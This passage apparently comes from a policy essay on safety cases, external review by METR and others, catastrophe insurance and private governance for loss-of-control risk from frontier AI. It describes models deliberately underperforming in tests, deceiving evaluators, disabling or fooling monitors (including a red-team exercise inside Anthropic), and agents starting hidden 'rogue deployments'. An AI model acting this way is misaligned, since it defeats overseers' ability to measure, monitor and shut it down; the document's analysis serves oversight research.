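A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says Britain introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965. The firm still chooses its risks and controls, but it must persuade someone else that those choices are adequate. British offshore operators can't start running an installation until the regulator accepts their case, and the proposed MONITOR Act would give American officials a comparable power over AI models.

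The hypothetical coding firm put the yearly chance of losing control of its agent at one in 10,000 and accepted the risk. If the firm had to submit a safety case, the regulator could ask what evidence supported that figure and reject the case if there was none.

For loss of control, the case should start with a claim that is specific enough to be wrong. For example, a developer might claim that a given model, with specified tools and used by specified staff, has less than a stated chance of causing a stated amount of harm in the next six months. It would then list the ways the model could cause that harm and show why each was unlikely enough. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds agreement in the literature on three types of argument a developer can use.

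| Argument | What the developer must show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model couldn't cause the harm even if it tried | It may hide its abilities in tests, and the next model may be more capable |
| Control | Safeguards would stop the model if it tried | The model may disable a monitor, or people may ignore an alert |
| Alignment | The model wouldn't try | Good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real use |

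*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) divides the risk similarly, into a misaligned motive, the capability to do harm and the evasion of monitoring, and breaks these down into 13 aspects that a developer can measure. If a model needs all three to escape control, ruling out any one would be enough. But each is hard to rule out, so a careful developer would want more than one argument. Two independent arguments that each had a 10% chance of being wrong would both be wrong only 1% of the time. In practice they might fail together, because a model that can fool its evaluators may also be able to fool its monitors.

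### Six reviewers and Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published an inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that a misaligned model inside the company could cause severe harm only if it had both basic situational awareness (roughly, an understanding of what it is and its circumstances) and the stealth of the most skilled humans. Tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities.

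*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes what six outside reviewers found after each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. Several of their objections concerned scope. The case didn't define severe harm. "Internal deployment" could have meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the case covered a person misusing a scheming model, or harm from an honest mistake. Google DeepMind had named mistakes and interactions among several agents as risks in other work, but its safety framework didn't cover them.

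The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of unintended orders and lost the firm more than $460 million within 45 minutes, though this is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Neither event required concealment, but both were accidents, whereas Google DeepMind was considering deliberate action by a model. Still, a misaligned model with the same access could do similar damage on purpose, and would need to avoid notice only until the update went out.

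Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests gave only weak support for the claim that the model would lack these abilities in real use, partly because nothing proved that it hadn't deliberately underperformed. They held the case to the standards for a release decision, which are harsh for a research paper, although they couldn't establish whether Google DeepMind had used the case to make one. They also praised the company for openly setting out its argument and some of the argument's weaknesses, which made their criticism possible.

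One way to repair such a case is to consider more than one theory of how harm happens. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* raises the same objection about stealth. But it finds that a fuller example, for a company called RobotCorp, overcomes the objection by examining each route to harm and adding controls.

### Paper safety

The main criticism of safety cases is that the firm starts from the conclusion that its product is safe and then looks for support. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that a developer might even unknowingly choose tests that are unlikely to reveal a dangerous ability. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes another criticism, that safety cases can give false assurance because they are very hard to write well and to review.

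Safety engineers call the result "paper safety". A British Nimrod surveillance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people preparing the case had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, has argued that safety cases make people reason worse, and that AI developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

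Feakins and colleagues reply that in a proper safety case, a developer collects evidence from the first design decisions until the system goes out of use. They think AI researchers have mostly borrowed the last step, in which a developer tests a finished model and argues that it is safe because nothing bad turned up. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. In a case that covered training, the developer would have to explain, for instance, what it did about runs that rewarded agents for probing their surroundings, as some of OpenAI's runs did.

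Another reply is to make criticism part of the method. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) asks authors to search systematically for "defeaters", reasons the argument might fail, and to consider a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe. A firm could write weak counter-cases against itself, so outsiders should write at least some of them. Barrett and colleagues wrote three against Google DeepMind's case. In one, they questioned its reliance on human oversight, because people get tired of alerts and can't read everything a model produces.

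This kind of review takes little work by the standards of frontier AI. The whole exercise took about four months of one person's working time. But it produced only one round of comments, and a developer that releases a model every few months may not want to wait for a second round.

### What outside evaluators saw in 2025 and 2026

METR, the non-profit that later helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, gained much more access to frontier models over these two years. To evaluate GPT-5 before its release, METR used AI to help review the model's reasoning and sent OpenAI a checklist of questions, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). The answers made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading. In October 2025, it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, according to METR's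 *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and an outsider who sees both can say whether the company has hidden anything important.

METR (2026) did the same for Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe through the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". But METR found several parts of the reasoning weak, noted some mild misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. METR said its confidence rested partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A review this late can't stop a dangerous release, but it can improve the next decision, and Anthropic did revise its report.

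METR came closest to finding an unlisted risk when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR objects that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. If research went three times as fast while people still did part of the work, a developer would have a third of the time to prepare safeguards for the next model. Anthropic had automated research on its list, so this was a gap within a listed risk, but a developer that watched only for full automation could have missed the danger.

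In early 2026 METR also made its own assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so it didn't have to start from a developer's argument. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It thought the agents couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down.

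A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Current models must do most of their difficult reasoning in writing, so METR thinks they would find it very hard to evade the monitors in the same way. A certification audit that checked whether Anthropic had monitoring software would probably have found nothing wrong.

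METR credits donors for its growth, so unlike the Gujarat auditors, it doesn't depend on fees from the firms it inspects. But it does depend on those firms for access. A company that dislikes a finding can offer less access next time, and OpenAI set the terms of the six-day investigation by Wijk and colleagues.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has also worked largely by agreement with developers. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that it had given the institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and versions of a model that didn't refuse harmful requests, so that the institute could test the protection against biological misuse. Tests with such deep access can show that a safeguard against a listed risk is weak, but they are less likely to reveal that the developer has left out a different risk. The European Commission is better placed to find such omissions because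 it can demand access and doesn't need the developer to agree on what it examines.

### Compulsory catastrophe insurance

An insurer has a financial reason to look for risks that a firm has left out, because the insurer must pay if they materialise. In the earlier example, a control that cost $50 million a year and halved a 0.1% yearly chance of $1,000 billion of harm saved a firm worth $10 billion only $5 million a year. Suppose the law required the firm to carry $100 billion of cover and the insurer charged exactly the expected claim. The control would then cut the yearly premium from $100 million to $50 million, which would match its cost. With only $10 billion of cover, the premium would fall by just $5 million a year.

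Trout argues for a narrow insurance mandate that would cover a few major developers for catastrophes that ordinary policies usually exclude, preferably through a single specialised insurer that the developers owned together. He would bar "pure captives", insurers owned by the one firm they insure, because they would in effect let that firm judge itself. The insurer could set premiums by risk, inspect its members, pay for safety research and refuse cover to a reckless developer. He accepts that insurance can make firms more careless, since somebody else pays for the damage, and that it reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh that carelessness.

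The losses may be too large to insure. Trout and colleagues think that insurers, if they cooperate, could provide billions of dollars of cover for businesses using AI agents by 2030, but covering the loss in the example would take $100 billion. If five developers each had a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a loss of that size, fair premiums would bring in $500 million a year, and the insurer would need 200 years to save enough for one claim. Nuclear power has the same problem. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues explain in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that an American law of 1957 caps the industry's liability for a nuclear accident at the most insurance it can obtain, but the cap does not limit the damage itself. A government could promise to pay for whatever insurance doesn't cover, but taxpayers would then bear the worst losses and the insurer would have less reason to prevent them.

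Pricing is also difficult because there are no past catastrophes to count and AI changes faster than insurers' statistical models. Trout and colleagues suggest using performance test scores in place of claims data. This could work well for an agent that sometimes gives wrong refunds, but it would work less well for a deceptive model, which might earn its developer a discount by behaving well in the tests.

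Insurers may not yet be good judges of AI risk. In one survey that Trout and colleagues cite, nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one in five businesses said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different questions, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Insurers also carry much of their AI risk in older policies that don't mention AI and weren't priced to cover it. Some have begun to exclude AI losses, which protects them but doesn't make the technology safer.

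An insurer that competes for customers may also charge too little or ask too few questions. A single mutual insurer wouldn't have to compete, but the firms it inspected would own it. They would have some reason to be strict with one another, since they would all pay for one member's disaster. But they would also all benefit from low premiums and easy conditions.

### Private governance bodies

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise private bodies to certify AI developers. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that met a body's heightened standard of care would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Several bodies could compete and try different approaches, and Ball expects such a system to adapt faster than a central government regulator.

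The proposal helps with scope because the bodies would oversee the whole company, not just particular models. They could examine research practices and models that the company never releases, such as the internal prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. But the legal protection covers misuse by customers, so a developer would get no direct reward for reducing the risk that its own agents escape control. It would benefit only indirectly, if the body made controls against that risk a condition of the certificate.

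The bodies might also give in to their clients. A developer that could choose among them might choose the one with the shortest list of risks, as plants in Gujarat could shop for a lenient auditor. Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from finance, where researchers compared a credit rating agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. A private body that relied on the developer's staff for much of its checking, as the FAA relied on Boeing's, might not hear about the most important changes.

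Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and the government would oversee the bodies. The government could also assign each developer to a body at random and pay the body a fixed fee from a central fund. Developers could then not choose a lenient reviewer, but the bodies would compete much less for clients, and Ball hopes this competition will improve them.
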